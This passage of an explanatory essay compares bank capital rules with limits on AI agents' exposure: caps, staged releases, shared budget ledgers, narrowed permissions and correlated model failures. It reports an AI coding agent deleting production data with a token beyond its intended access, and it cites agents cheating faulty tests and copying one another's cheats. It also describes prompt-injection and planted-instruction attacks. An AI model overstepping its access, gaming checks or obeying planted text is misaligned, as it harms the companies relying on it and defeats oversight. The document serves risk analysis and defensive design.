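Short records may explain why simple measures can do better. When Haldane and Madouros simulated share-price movements, they knew the true form of the model that generated them. A much simpler model still made better forecasts until they had about 400 years of daily data, because they could estimate its few parameters more accurately.

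They also compared VaR forecasts for real shares. A simple weighted average of past movements did about as well as a GARCH model for portfolios of two or three shares, and its advantage grew as they added more. This is consistent with O'Brien and Szerszen's finding that GARCH models had fewer breaches than banks' own VaR in the crisis, because those models used only each bank's total profit or loss and so had few parameters to estimate.

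### Safe assets become expensive

A flat limit requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan. A bank whose risk-weighted requirement is lower than its leverage requirement can replace safe assets with riskier, more profitable ones without needing more capital.

The bank in the example needs $3 billion under the leverage ratio and only $0.4 billion under the 8% rule. It could swap about $34 billion of its securities for company loans with a 100% risk weight before the 8% rule required more than $3 billion. If the securities really were safe, the leverage ratio would have made the bank riskier than its capital requirement suggests.

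A leverage ratio seems to lead banks to take slightly more risk, but the additional capital more than makes up for it. Grill, Lang and Smith found this in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk Taking and Bank Stability*, using a theoretical model and data on a large sample of European banks. They also found that highly leveraged banks became considerably less likely to fail. This is a good argument for having a leverage ratio, although it doesn't show how high the ratio should be.

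Business can also move to lenders that the rules don't cover. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, blames excessive capital requirements for part of the shift of mortgage business to nonbanks over the past 15 years. In December 2025 she told Congress that nonbanks were still gaining market share without having to meet the same standards as banks, according to Mondaq's *FRB, FDIC, OCC and NCUA Testify at Congressional Oversight Hearings*.

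This objection applies to any costly capital rule. Bowman's mortgage example, for instance, partly concerns special rules for the right to collect mortgage payments, which are separate from the leverage ratio. Large-exposure limits offer some protection after activity has moved to nonbanks, because they restrict how much a bank can lend to any one of them. But they don't restrict how much risk a nonbank takes or how much it borrows from all banks combined.

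### American rules in 2025 and 2026

Regulators can also weaken a limit when a crisis seems remote. The latest American changes show that this can be hard to tell apart from correcting a limit that was too strict.

The largest American banking groups used to need a leverage ratio of 5%, and their insured bank subsidiaries needed 6%. In November 2025, regulators reduced both requirements to 3% plus half of an existing surcharge for size and interconnectedness, with the total capped at 4% for subsidiaries. The rule took effect in April 2026, though banks could adopt it from January.

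Federal Reserve staff argued for the change in *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (Aiken, Hewko and colleagues, 2025). The leverage ratio had often determined how much capital a bank needed, which discouraged low-risk business such as trading US government bonds. Staff estimated that the rule would reduce required capital by $13 billion for the groups and by about $219 billion for their bank subsidiaries. The first figure is much smaller because other rules still require the groups to keep almost all of that capital, although they can now hold more of it outside the insured banks.

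Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the change. In his *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), he argued that a parent company may not rescue its bank, and Silicon Valley Bank's parent did not. He also expected banks to pay out the freed capital or use it for more profitable business than trading government bonds. Even if they traded more bonds in normal times, they would have no spare capital left in a crisis, and their own VaR limits would also make them cut back their trading.

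Another governor, Stephen Miran, supported the change but wanted to go further. In his *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), he proposed excluding US government bonds and central bank reserves from the calculation, which would have brought back a risk weight of zero for those assets. Barr had already warned in his *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Proposal* (2025) that if the US did this, other countries would exempt their own government debt. The final rule did not include the exemption.

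Bowman said that by October 2026 banks were using the extra room to hold more government bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). Supporters of the change had hoped for this, but it doesn't answer Barr's objection, which was mainly about what banks would do in a crisis.

Regulators proposed revisions to the risk-weighted rules in March 2026 that would go further than a floor by stopping the largest banks from using their own models to set capital for loans. Banks could still use models for trading risks, with a standard calculation as a fallback. The regulators estimated that the proposals for the largest banks, together with the stress test changes, would cut those banks' requirements for the highest-quality capital by about 4.8%, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. On 1 December 2026, Bowman said she expected the Federal Reserve to complete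 the rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

Regulators are reducing the leverage requirement and the total risk-weighted requirement within about a year of each other. They say that banks would still have much more capital than before 2008, and a limit can be too strict. But Barr points out that the loss of group-level capital from the leverage change is small, about $13 billion, only because the risk-weighted rules remain in place. Without them, the loss would be about $209 billion.

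### Why keep both?

With both rules in force, and leaving aside the additional buffers that large banks need, a bank's required capital is the larger of two amounts:

$$K = \max\left(0.03 \times \text{total exposure},\; 0.08 \times \text{risk-weighted assets}\right)$$

The table shows how much a bank with $3 billion of capital could hold.

| Type of asset | Risk weight | 8% rule alone | Leverage ratio alone | Both rules |
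|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities that the model rates as very safe | 5% | $750 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Company loans | 100% | $37.5 billion | $100 billion | $37.5 billion |

If the model is wrong about the securities, the 8% rule alone lets the bank accumulate $750 billion of them, and a 0.4% loss on them would make it insolvent. The leverage ratio prevents this even if nobody finds the error. But the leverage ratio alone would let the bank hold $100 billion of company loans, far more than the 8% rule allows. Regulators kept both rules because each limits the assets that the other encourages banks to hold too much of.

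Regulators still have to decide how high to set the leverage ratio. The 3% ratio requires more capital than the 8% rule only when a bank's average risk weight is below 37.5%. Haldane and Madouros calculated that protecting the world's largest banks from failure in the crisis would have required a leverage ratio above 7%, while about 4% would have given the best balance between missed failures and false alarms. A 7% ratio would require more capital than the 8% rule for any bank with an average risk weight below 87.5%. It would protect much better against a faulty model, but it would also give many more banks a reason to replace safe assets with risky ones.

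## How can exposure be limited without knowing the failure rate?

A bank's large-exposure limit applies regardless of how likely a borrower is to default. A company that deploys an AI agent can likewise limit what the agent can reach, how much each action can commit, how many actions it takes before someone checks them, and how many users get a new version at once. It can also delay when actions take effect, so that people have time to undo them.

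The table shows each kind of limit applied to the payments agent. In this example, the company keeps $20 million in its main account and has sold the agent to 1,000 customers, each with its own cap of $100,000 a day.

| What the company restricts | Example | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The agent pays from its own account, topped up to $100,000 each morning, and can't touch the main account | $100,000 a day instead of $20 million |
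| Size of each action | No payment above $500 | $500 a payment, with no limit on the total |
| Actions before a check | After 200 payments of up to $500, the agent stops until someone has checked them | $100,000 |
| Users of a new version | 10 of the 1,000 customers get it first | $1 million a day instead of $100 million |
| Actions that nobody can undo | The bank holds every payment for two days, and the company checks payments daily | Nothing, if the check finds every wrong payment |

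### What each limit leaves open

A limit on the size of each payment does little by itself to reduce the total at risk. If all ten million daily tasks were $500 payments, the agent could still send out $5 billion a day.

The limit also has to apply to the right quantity. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, give an example from options trading. An agent sells a contract that obliges the agent's owner to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the other side chooses to sell, and buys a second contract that lets the owner sell 100 shares at $95 each. Together the contracts bring in $100. If the shares become worthless, the owner loses $5 a share, or $500, less the $100 earned, which makes the maximum loss $400. But if an attacker persuades the agent to leave out the second contract, the maximum loss rises to $9,900, although the order is no larger.

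Of the 26 options-trading agents that Wang and Saxena examined, 13 could take positions with no limit on the loss. Among the 22 that could place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model before an order went through, but only four calculated and limited the largest possible loss. The payments company would have the same problem if its agent could pay a $500 deposit that committed the company to a $50,000 contract.

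How well a limit on the number of actions before a check reduces exposure depends on how good the check is. A person could approve each payment in advance, but people tend to say yes. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but if reviewers approved wrong payments at the same rate, $100,000 of attempted wrong payments would still cost $93,000. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend that software block clearly dangerous actions and approve low-risk ones, so that people review only the rest.

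A gradual release limits how many customers a faulty version can harm before anyone notices. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million Windows devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. If the update had gone to 1% of those devices first, with a pause to check them, about 80,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists additional deployment stages among the changes the company made afterwards. After two global outages in late 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare worked to make configuration changes safer and failures smaller in a project called "Fail Small".

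Each stage has to last long enough for failures to appear. Suppose a new version of the payments agent goes to 10 customers on the first day, 100 on the second and all 1,000 on the third. If it misdirects every payment and someone notices within a day, the loss is at most $1 million. If nobody notices for three days, it could be $111 million. CrowdStrike's fault appeared almost at once, but a rare failure probably wouldn't appear at any stage. A version that fails once in a hundred million tasks and handles 100,000 tasks a day for a week has less than a 1% chance of failing in that time.

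Delay helps most when someone checks often. If the bank holds each payment for $h$ days, the company notices errors after $d$ days, and the daily cap is $C$, the largest loss is

$$L_{\max} = C \times \max(0,\; d-h)$$

With a cap of $100,000 and a two-day hold, a weekly check allows a loss of $500,000 and a daily check allows none.

Many actions can't be held the way a payment can. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, argue that an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, someone has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. They gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read data, they put 115 in the class that is hardest to undo. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, 75 matched the draft labels and 67 were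 rated harder to undo. A company should therefore test an undo procedure before relying on it. Few agent systems have one for payments or deletions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that reversing effects outside the system was among the rarest capabilities.

### Limits in the prompt

An agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. A fault or a fraudster's hidden text that leads it to misdirect a payment might also lead it to ignore the limit. The limit would then hold only with some probability, which the company would have to estimate. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that damage depends on what the agent is able to do, and that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of its abilities.

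Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents avoid tools more powerful than a task requires. They gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with three modest tools and three powerful ones. Any one of the six was enough to complete the task. Six models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of cases, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%. Even the better models used powerful tools more often when the modest ones returned temporary errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool 5 times without trying a modest one, 13 times after trying one, and 35 times after trying two. Instructions to prefer modest tools gave only limited protection once errors occurred.

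*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a trading agent for prediction markets and the separate software that enforces its limits. Before any order goes out, the software checks it against caps on each trade, on the total at risk and on each event, since several contracts can depend on the same event. It also closes positions that have lost too much and blocks new ones if the whole portfolio falls too far.

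An agent can still have too much influence over a check that runs in separate software. Wang and Saxena describe a broker, tastytrade, that accepts an agent's order only with a token from a trial run. The agent requests the token itself and uses it within 60 seconds, so the check confirms that the order matches the trial run, but nobody else has looked at the order.

The software also has to check the balance and deduct the payment in a single step. If ten copies of the payments agent read a balance of $500 at the same moment, and each pays $500, they overspend by $4,500. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets for using language models, and lists race conditions of this kind among the causes. In Khan's tests, agents that shared a budget without proper locking overspent in all 30 runs, while a correctly locked counter prevented overspending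 every time. Khan also notes that many existing tools only raise an alert after the agent has spent the money.

### Permissions wider than intended

An exposure bound can be wrong because the company is mistaken about what its agent can access. In spring 2026, a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a data volume at the cloud provider Railway, using an access token it found elsewhere in the company's files. The deletion took nine seconds. Cursor's instructions prohibited destructive commands in Git, the version-control system, unless the user asked for them, but the agent didn't use Git to delete the data.

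PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and its chief executive said the company didn't know the token could also delete production data. Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make it obvious which to choose. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway recovered the data and announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now applies to both routes (Railway, 2026).

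PocketOS would have estimated that the token exposed only a few domain settings. The payments company could make the same mistake if it capped the agent's own account at $100,000 but left a token for the $20 million account in a file the agent can read.

Such excess permissions seem to be common. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed. In their own example, an agent that summarises the open issues of one project needs two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in every project the user can access.

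A company can narrow permissions at several levels, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). For the payments agent, it could hide the tool that changes suppliers' bank details, allow a payment only when the current task requires one, and restrict the recipient and amount to those on the matched invoice. It could also remove bank details from the text the model reads, and give any sub-agent only the permissions its subtask requires.

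Permissions that are harmless separately, such as reading confidential files and sending email, can be dangerous together. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, built a system that tracks what an agent has done in a session and blocks prohibited combinations. It stopped all 544 attempted data thefts in a standard test, but when Muruaga removed one rule, 39.9% of them succeeded. The system let through 60% of attacks that needed only one permitted action, such as a payment to the wrong person. A limit on payment amounts would still apply to that payment, which is a reason to use such limits alongside the system.

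### Fifty purchasing agents

Limits on individual agents can still allow a combined loss larger than a company can afford. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a company with fifty agents that buy supplies. Each agent has a rate limit and can spend up to $50,000 per order. The company tolerates up to $250,000 of irreversible loss per day. The median order is about $15,000, and the company can recover 75% of an order's value on average.

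The agents normally buy at different times and place about 24 orders a day in total. A supplier's price alert makes each agent a hundred times as likely to order for 50 of the day's 1,000 time steps, which adds about 125 orders. With only individual limits in force, the company's irreversible exposure exceeded $250,000 in all 300 simulated runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount, although no agent broke its own limit.

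Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's alternative is a shared ledger. Before an order goes out, the ledger reserves a charge $c$ for it, and refuses the order unless

$$\text{reserved} + \text{committed} + c \le B$$

where $B$ is the budget. The ledger applies this test to the agent, to its workflow and to the whole company in one indivisible step. If the order goes ahead, the reservation becomes a committed charge, and if it falls through, the ledger cancels the reservation.

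The ledger charges 52% of each order's value, an amount that the loss on an order should exceed only 5% of the time. With a budget of $250,000, the company's exposure never went above its tolerance in 300 runs, so the chance of an overrun under the simulated conditions is below 1.3% at 95% confidence. Exposure averaged 0.48 of the tolerance because the average loss is 25 cents per dollar of orders, while the ledger charges 52 cents ($0.25/0.52 = 0.48$).

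The advantage of the shared budget over individual limits grows with the number of agents. With ten agents, the individual limits kept exposure within the tolerance. Under the same limits, exposure reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with a thousand. The shared budget kept exposure near 0.48 times the tolerance in all three cases.

The shared budget also blocks more of the money when an attacker splits one large transfer into many small ones. Under the individual limits, the attacker moved the full $1.5 million. Under the shared budget, the attacker moved $459,000, however finely they divided the transfer. Also capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced that to $200,000.

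Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which stops all agents once observed losses reach the tolerance. With instant information, exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When information was delayed by 50 time steps, as long as the surge itself, the agents had already placed the orders by the time the breaker reacted, and exposure ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no shared control.

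The shared budget blocks ordinary orders when demand jumps. It admitted all of them before the surge but only 14% during it, and once the budget was gone, later orders had to wait until it was replenished. The ledger blocks the excess whether the surge is a shared mistake or a sensible response to rising prices. Letting a person approve up to 50 exceptions restored 93% of the orders after the surge but added $75,000 of exposure. Giving each workflow its own part of the budget let one workflow complete 89% of its orders, instead of 48%, when another malfunctioned.

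### Charges and losses

The ledger limits recorded charges, so real losses stay within $250,000 only if the charges are high enough. The company doesn't have to estimate how often its agents make bad purchases, but it still has to estimate how severe the losses would be.

Charging every order at full value avoids this estimate only if no order can lose more than it costs. That is true of a crate of supplies but not of the options contracts above. In a simulation with a mix of refundable and final orders, a ledger that charged the two types differently allowed 1.8 times as much business as one that charged full value. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types of order were more alike.

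In the simulation, when estimation errors made charges half what they should have been, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, with no sign of trouble in the ledger. When they made charges four times too high, only 5% of the proposed business went through, which managers would notice immediately. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved $1 million, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs.

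The hardest error to prevent is recoveries failing together. A price shock that makes everyone order may also make it harder to cancel or resell the goods. When average recovery fell from 75% to 25% during the surge, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Each dollar of such orders loses 75 cents on average but is charged at only 52 cents, so if these orders filled the ledger, the expected loss would be 1.44 times the tolerance. Raising the charges after detecting the problem worked only if detection was almost instant. With a delay of five time steps, the company still exceeded its tolerance in 39% of runs, and with a delay of ten, detection made no difference.

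Ordinary severity is still much easier to estimate than a failure probability of one in a hundred million. Every cancelled or returned order provides data, so the company doesn't have to wait for an agent to fail. But data from ordinary days give little information about recoveries in a crisis. Counting orders at full value, at least those that might fail together, would protect the company in a crisis without an estimate of recoveries.

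Khan's budgets for language models have the same weakness on a smaller scale. The software has to reserve money for each call before it knows the cost, so by default it uses a cautious estimate and reserves four to six times the actual cost. Even so, the guarantee doesn't cover reasoning models, because providers also charge for hidden reasoning whose length the software can't limit in advance.

All the results for the purchasing agents come from a simulation in which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the distribution of recoveries and knew the right charge. A real company would have to estimate both, so its bound on losses would be less reliable. But the simulated ledger didn't credit refunds, so it probably refused more orders than a real one would need to.

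### Pressure to raise the limits

Refused orders give managers a reason to ask for a bigger budget. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler doubled the budget to $500,000 without changing the company's tolerance, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 33% of runs. It did so in 32% of runs when charges were half as high as they should have been. Similar results are expected because both changes let through twice as many orders. Average exposure would be about 0.96 of the tolerance, so an unlucky set of recoveries is enough to exceed it.

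Limits on actions can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes and require people to approve many of its actions. On 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack, Muruaga's restrictions reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points if a person could approve some of the blocked actions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and found that their rules would have required approval 1,904 times. If the payments agent needed approval that often, its ten million daily tasks would generate about 16 million requests a day. Huang and Zhou describe the "central challenge" of this approach as finding the tightest containment that still lets an agent do its job.

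A cap can also be too low. Suppose the payments company has $130,000 of legitimate bills on the last day of each month. Its daily cap of $100,000 would delay $30,000 of them. Permanently raising the cap to $130,000 would increase the most the company could lose in a year by almost $11 million, while raising it only on those twelve days would add $360,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend handling exceptions similarly, with a separate allowance that someone has to approve and that leaves the ordinary budget unchanged.

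Parkinson and colleagues propose making such increases expire by default. Under their scheme, an agent starts with few permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within boundaries set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget, and powerful permissions and repeated requests use more of it. If an agent keeps needing the same permission, its owner decides whether to make it permanent.

The idea goes back to a 2004 proposal to give American intelligence staff "risk tokens" to spend on access to secret documents. Researchers who later developed similar schemes worried that employees would use up their tokens just before they expired. An AI agent has no motive to do this unless someone gives it one, but it also has no reason to save its budget, so software has to enforce the limit. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested whether agents would use the prices sensibly.

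### When one failure is enough

A cap on payments works because a hundred wrong payments cost about a hundred times as much as one. Some harms don't grow in proportion to the number of failures, so limiting the number of failures doesn't limit the harm.

Damage that spreads by itself is one example. Suppose the 1,000 customers' agents can message one another, and a fraudster plants an instruction in one of them. If every affected agent passes it on to two new ones within an hour, all 1,000 could have it after nine hours. Each would stay within its own cap, but together they could lose $100 million a day. If the company divided the customers into groups of 50 that couldn't exchange messages, the same attack could cost at most $5 million a day. This limit on reach fails if the instruction can pass between groups some other way, for instance through a supplier's website that all the agents read.

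Some evidence suggests that a single instruction can affect many agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined public test runs in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same external action as a result. The agents found the instruction in a shared resource and didn't pass it to one another, so the figure indicates how many might obey it but not how fast it would spread. If an agent released self-copying malware on the internet, the company's limits would cover only the initial release.

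The harm from disclosing dangerous information is even harder to limit, because the first disclosure can cause most of it. Waghmare and Sufi point out that deleting a public message doesn't make its readers forget it, and that a backup can't undo a disclosure. Restricting an agent's access protects secrets kept in files, since the agent can't reveal the contents of a file it can't access, whatever an attacker tells it, but this doesn't stop the model from revealing dangerous knowledge it acquired in training.

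A developer could instead restrict who can use the model, or how often. But if one answer is enough to cause the harm, fewer requests make the harm less likely without making it smaller. Suppose a developer cuts use from ten million requests a day to 10,000. If the failure probability is one in a hundred million per request, the daily chance of at least one dangerous answer falls from 9.5% to 0.01%. If it is one in 10,000, the daily chance is still 63% after the cut. The developer therefore has to estimate the failure probability to know how much protection the limit gives.

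## Which lessons from finance carry over to AI systems?

Nagaraj and Lee, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, examined which of the methods banks use to manage risk also work for AI agents. They think supervisory routines, such as keeping a register of every model in use and having independent staff check each one for flaws, carry over almost unchanged. In their view, the standard formula for credit losses carries over with a serious caveat, and bank capital doesn't carry over at all.

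### When one cause raises every factor

The three factors in Nagaraj and Lee's version of the credit formula for agents are the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its reach. The probability grows with the number of steps the agent takes between human checks, so twelve steps that each have a 0.4% chance of harm give a 4.7% chance overall. Severity counts only the harm that nobody can recover, and reach is the number of accounts, records or dollars the agent can touch.

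A company will probably measure the three factors separately and multiply the averages. This goes wrong if one cause raises all of them. Suppose an attacker targets the payments agent on one day in a hundred:

| | Ordinary day | Day with an attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful action | 1% | 50% | 1.49% |
| Share of the loss not recovered | 10% | 80% | 10.7% |
| Amount within reach | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,090 |
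| Expected loss | $1 | $4,000 | $41 |

Multiplying the three averages gives $1.74, but the true expected loss is $41. The earlier chain-rule formula for expected loss avoids this error because each factor is conditional on the ones before it.

Bankers use the term *wrong-way risk* for cases such as a counterparty that owes a bank more money just as it becomes less able to pay. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a similar problem in 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, 3% of them under attack. An attack made harmful actions more likely, made losses harder to recover and extended the agent's reach. Multiplying the averages of these three factors, which ignores that they rise together, gave an expected loss of $838 a session, when the true figure was $1,775. One session in a thousand lost more than $373,000. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions, so a test without attackers would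 have missed nearly all of them.

The simulated attacks raised all three factors because Nagaraj and Lee designed them that way, and they stress that their numbers are only illustrative. If attacks raised just one factor, multiplying the averages would give the right answer. Real attackers have reasons to hide their traces and seek wider permissions, so some wrong-way risk seems likely, but the simulation can't show how much. A company can account for this risk by estimating losses separately with and without an attack, but it still needs to know how often attacks happen, which depends on the attackers.

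### Many agents on one model

Nagaraj and Lee argue that diversification, which protects a bank with many independent borrowers, can't protect agents built on the same foundation model (a general-purpose model that many products share), because a bad update or a universal jailbreak reaches all of them. Suppose such a common shock has probability $p$ and costs $M$ per agent, on top of independent losses that average $\mu$. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

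$$\text{ES}_\tau \to \frac{Mp}{1-\tau}+\mu, \qquad p \le 1-\tau$$

When many agents pool their losses, the independent losses per agent approach their average, but the shared part doesn't shrink. In one simulation, a single agent needed a buffer of $2,245 to cover its recoverable losses in 99% of cases. With 256 independent agents, the buffer fell to $153 per agent, but with 256 agents running on the same model, it fell only to $782.

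The result assumes that the shock affects the same share of agents however many there are. A company can change that share by using several models. The table uses the 1,000 customers from before, each of whom can lose at most $100,000 in a day. It assumes that each model has a 3% chance per year of a faulty update that costs each of its users the full $100,000 once, and it ignores all other losses.

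| | One model | Four models with independent faults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one faulty update in a year | 3% | 11.5% |
| Loss from one faulty update | $100 million | $25 million |
| Expected loss a year | $3 million | $3 million |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | $60 million | $28 million |
| Chance that every customer is hit in the same year | 3% | 1 in 1.2 million |

Using four models instead of one leaves the expected loss unchanged but makes at least one failure nearly four times as likely. This is worthwhile for a company that could survive losing $25 million but not $100 million. It increases the risk when a single failure can cause the whole harm, as with instructions for a dangerous chemical.

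The figure of 1 in 1.2 million depends heavily on the four models failing independently. If a tenth of each model's 3% came from faults that make all four fail together, the chance of losing everything would be at least 1 in 333.

Models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

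Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as excess similarity. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also found that this adjustment can hide real similarity if all the models in the sample are alike.

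For a company worried about joint failures, the dispute matters less than it seems. If four models misread the same invoice, the company loses as much whether the cause was a hard-to-read invoice or shared training data. Difficulty is a shared cause of failure too, as it was for the separately written programs that failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Using several suppliers should therefore help more against one supplier's faulty update than against a difficult or deceptive input.

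### Agents that copy one another

Agents that run on entirely different AI models can still fail together if they react to one another. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, each agent adds a share $\lambda$ of its peers' average harm to its own, which multiplies the average harm by $1/(1-\lambda)$. A constant $\lambda$ raises the average without creating a new common shock. But if agents defer to their peers more under stress, so that $\lambda$ rises from 0.1 to 0.6, average harm more than doubles across all the agents at once.

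Nagaraj and Lee call the idea that deference rises under stress a conjecture, and some of the evidence they cite is reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a herding experiment originally run on finance professionals. The models followed their own private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They followed the crowd more when told to maximise profit. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings placed in their context. It notes that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

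Stronger evidence against independence comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

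If a company tests agents one at a time, measures a 7% cheating rate, and assumes independence, it would estimate the chance that all four members of a team cheat at about 1 in 42,000. But if one agent goes first and each of the others has a 94% chance of copying an accepted cheat, the chance is about 1 in 17. The isolated test also has the wrong reference distribution, because in use an agent's input includes other agents' work.

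Catching cheats did not stop all later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A company might do better to remove rejected work from the shared record, though Vaid didn't test this.

The effect varied greatly between models and tasks. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem no agents in the networks cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. They make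 independence a poor default assumption for agents that read one another's work, but they don't provide a correlation that a payments company could use.

How far a failure spreads can change abruptly. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, let $\beta$ be the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. If $\beta$ is below one, outbreaks stay small. Above one, an outbreak can reach a share $S$ of all the agents, where

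$$S = 1-e^{-\beta S}$$

This gives 31% at $\beta=1.2$ and 80% at $\beta=2$. Suppose each compromised agent infects 0.8 others on average through shared passwords and persuades another 0.4 to take the same harmful action. A security team that checked only the passwords would think the system safe, but the two routes together give $\beta=1.2$. Adding them assumes that a persuaded agent can then spread the harm by both routes. If it can only persuade others, the outbreak in this example stays small.

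The exact threshold also depends on the agents being connected at random. Still, a company can reduce the number of connections without knowing how likely the first failure is. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) similarly suggests, based on a toy model, that keeping a system away from such a threshold can limit the probability of extreme losses.

### Is there an equivalent of bank capital?

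A bank can hold one pool of capital against all its losses because both are amounts of money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent. A single session might lose money, leak records and break a regulation, and these harms have no agreed common unit. The controls aren't interchangeable either, since spare hours of human review can't restore deleted data. Their effect also depends on how much control is already in place. In the simulation, the first unit of review reduced the 99% VaR by $4,056 and the last by only $589, whereas each dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss.

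Their last reason is that some harm is irreversible. This is convincing for a leaked medical file, but less so for another of their examples, a payment that nobody can recover. A company with $80,000 in reserve can fully repay a customer who has lost $80,000, just as bank capital covers the loss from a default without reversing the default.

If an agent can cause only financial losses, a reserve or an insurance policy works much like capital, particularly if a cap keeps the largest possible loss below the reserve. For an agent that advises on patients, however, compensation after a death is a poor substitute for preventing it. A company could still choose exchange rates between kinds of harm and calculate a single number. Nagaraj and Lee object that this hides a value judgement inside a constant. But a company already makes a similar judgement when it decides how much to spend on preventing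 leaks, and writing down the rate at least lets others dispute it.

One proposed alternative to a capital requirement is to list the combinations of controls that keep each kind of harm within its own limit, then choose the cheapest. A company then could not use a low financial risk to offset a serious privacy risk.

### Can detection replace prevention?

Nagaraj and Lee also claim that no amount of detection can make up for a lack of prevention when harm is irreversible. Suppose an irreversible loss costs at least $\theta$ and has probability $p$ per session. If controls can't stop it, then whatever else the company does,

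$$\text{ES}_\tau \ge \theta \min\left\{1, \frac{p}{1-\tau}\right\}$$

In the example, $\theta$ is $50,000, $p$ is about 0.59% and $\tau$ is 99%, so the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is at least about $30,000. In the simulation, the average was $148,000 because most irreversible losses were larger than $\theta$. The company in the example tolerates $2,500. It can calculate this minimum average before building any controls, but it needs an estimate of $p$.

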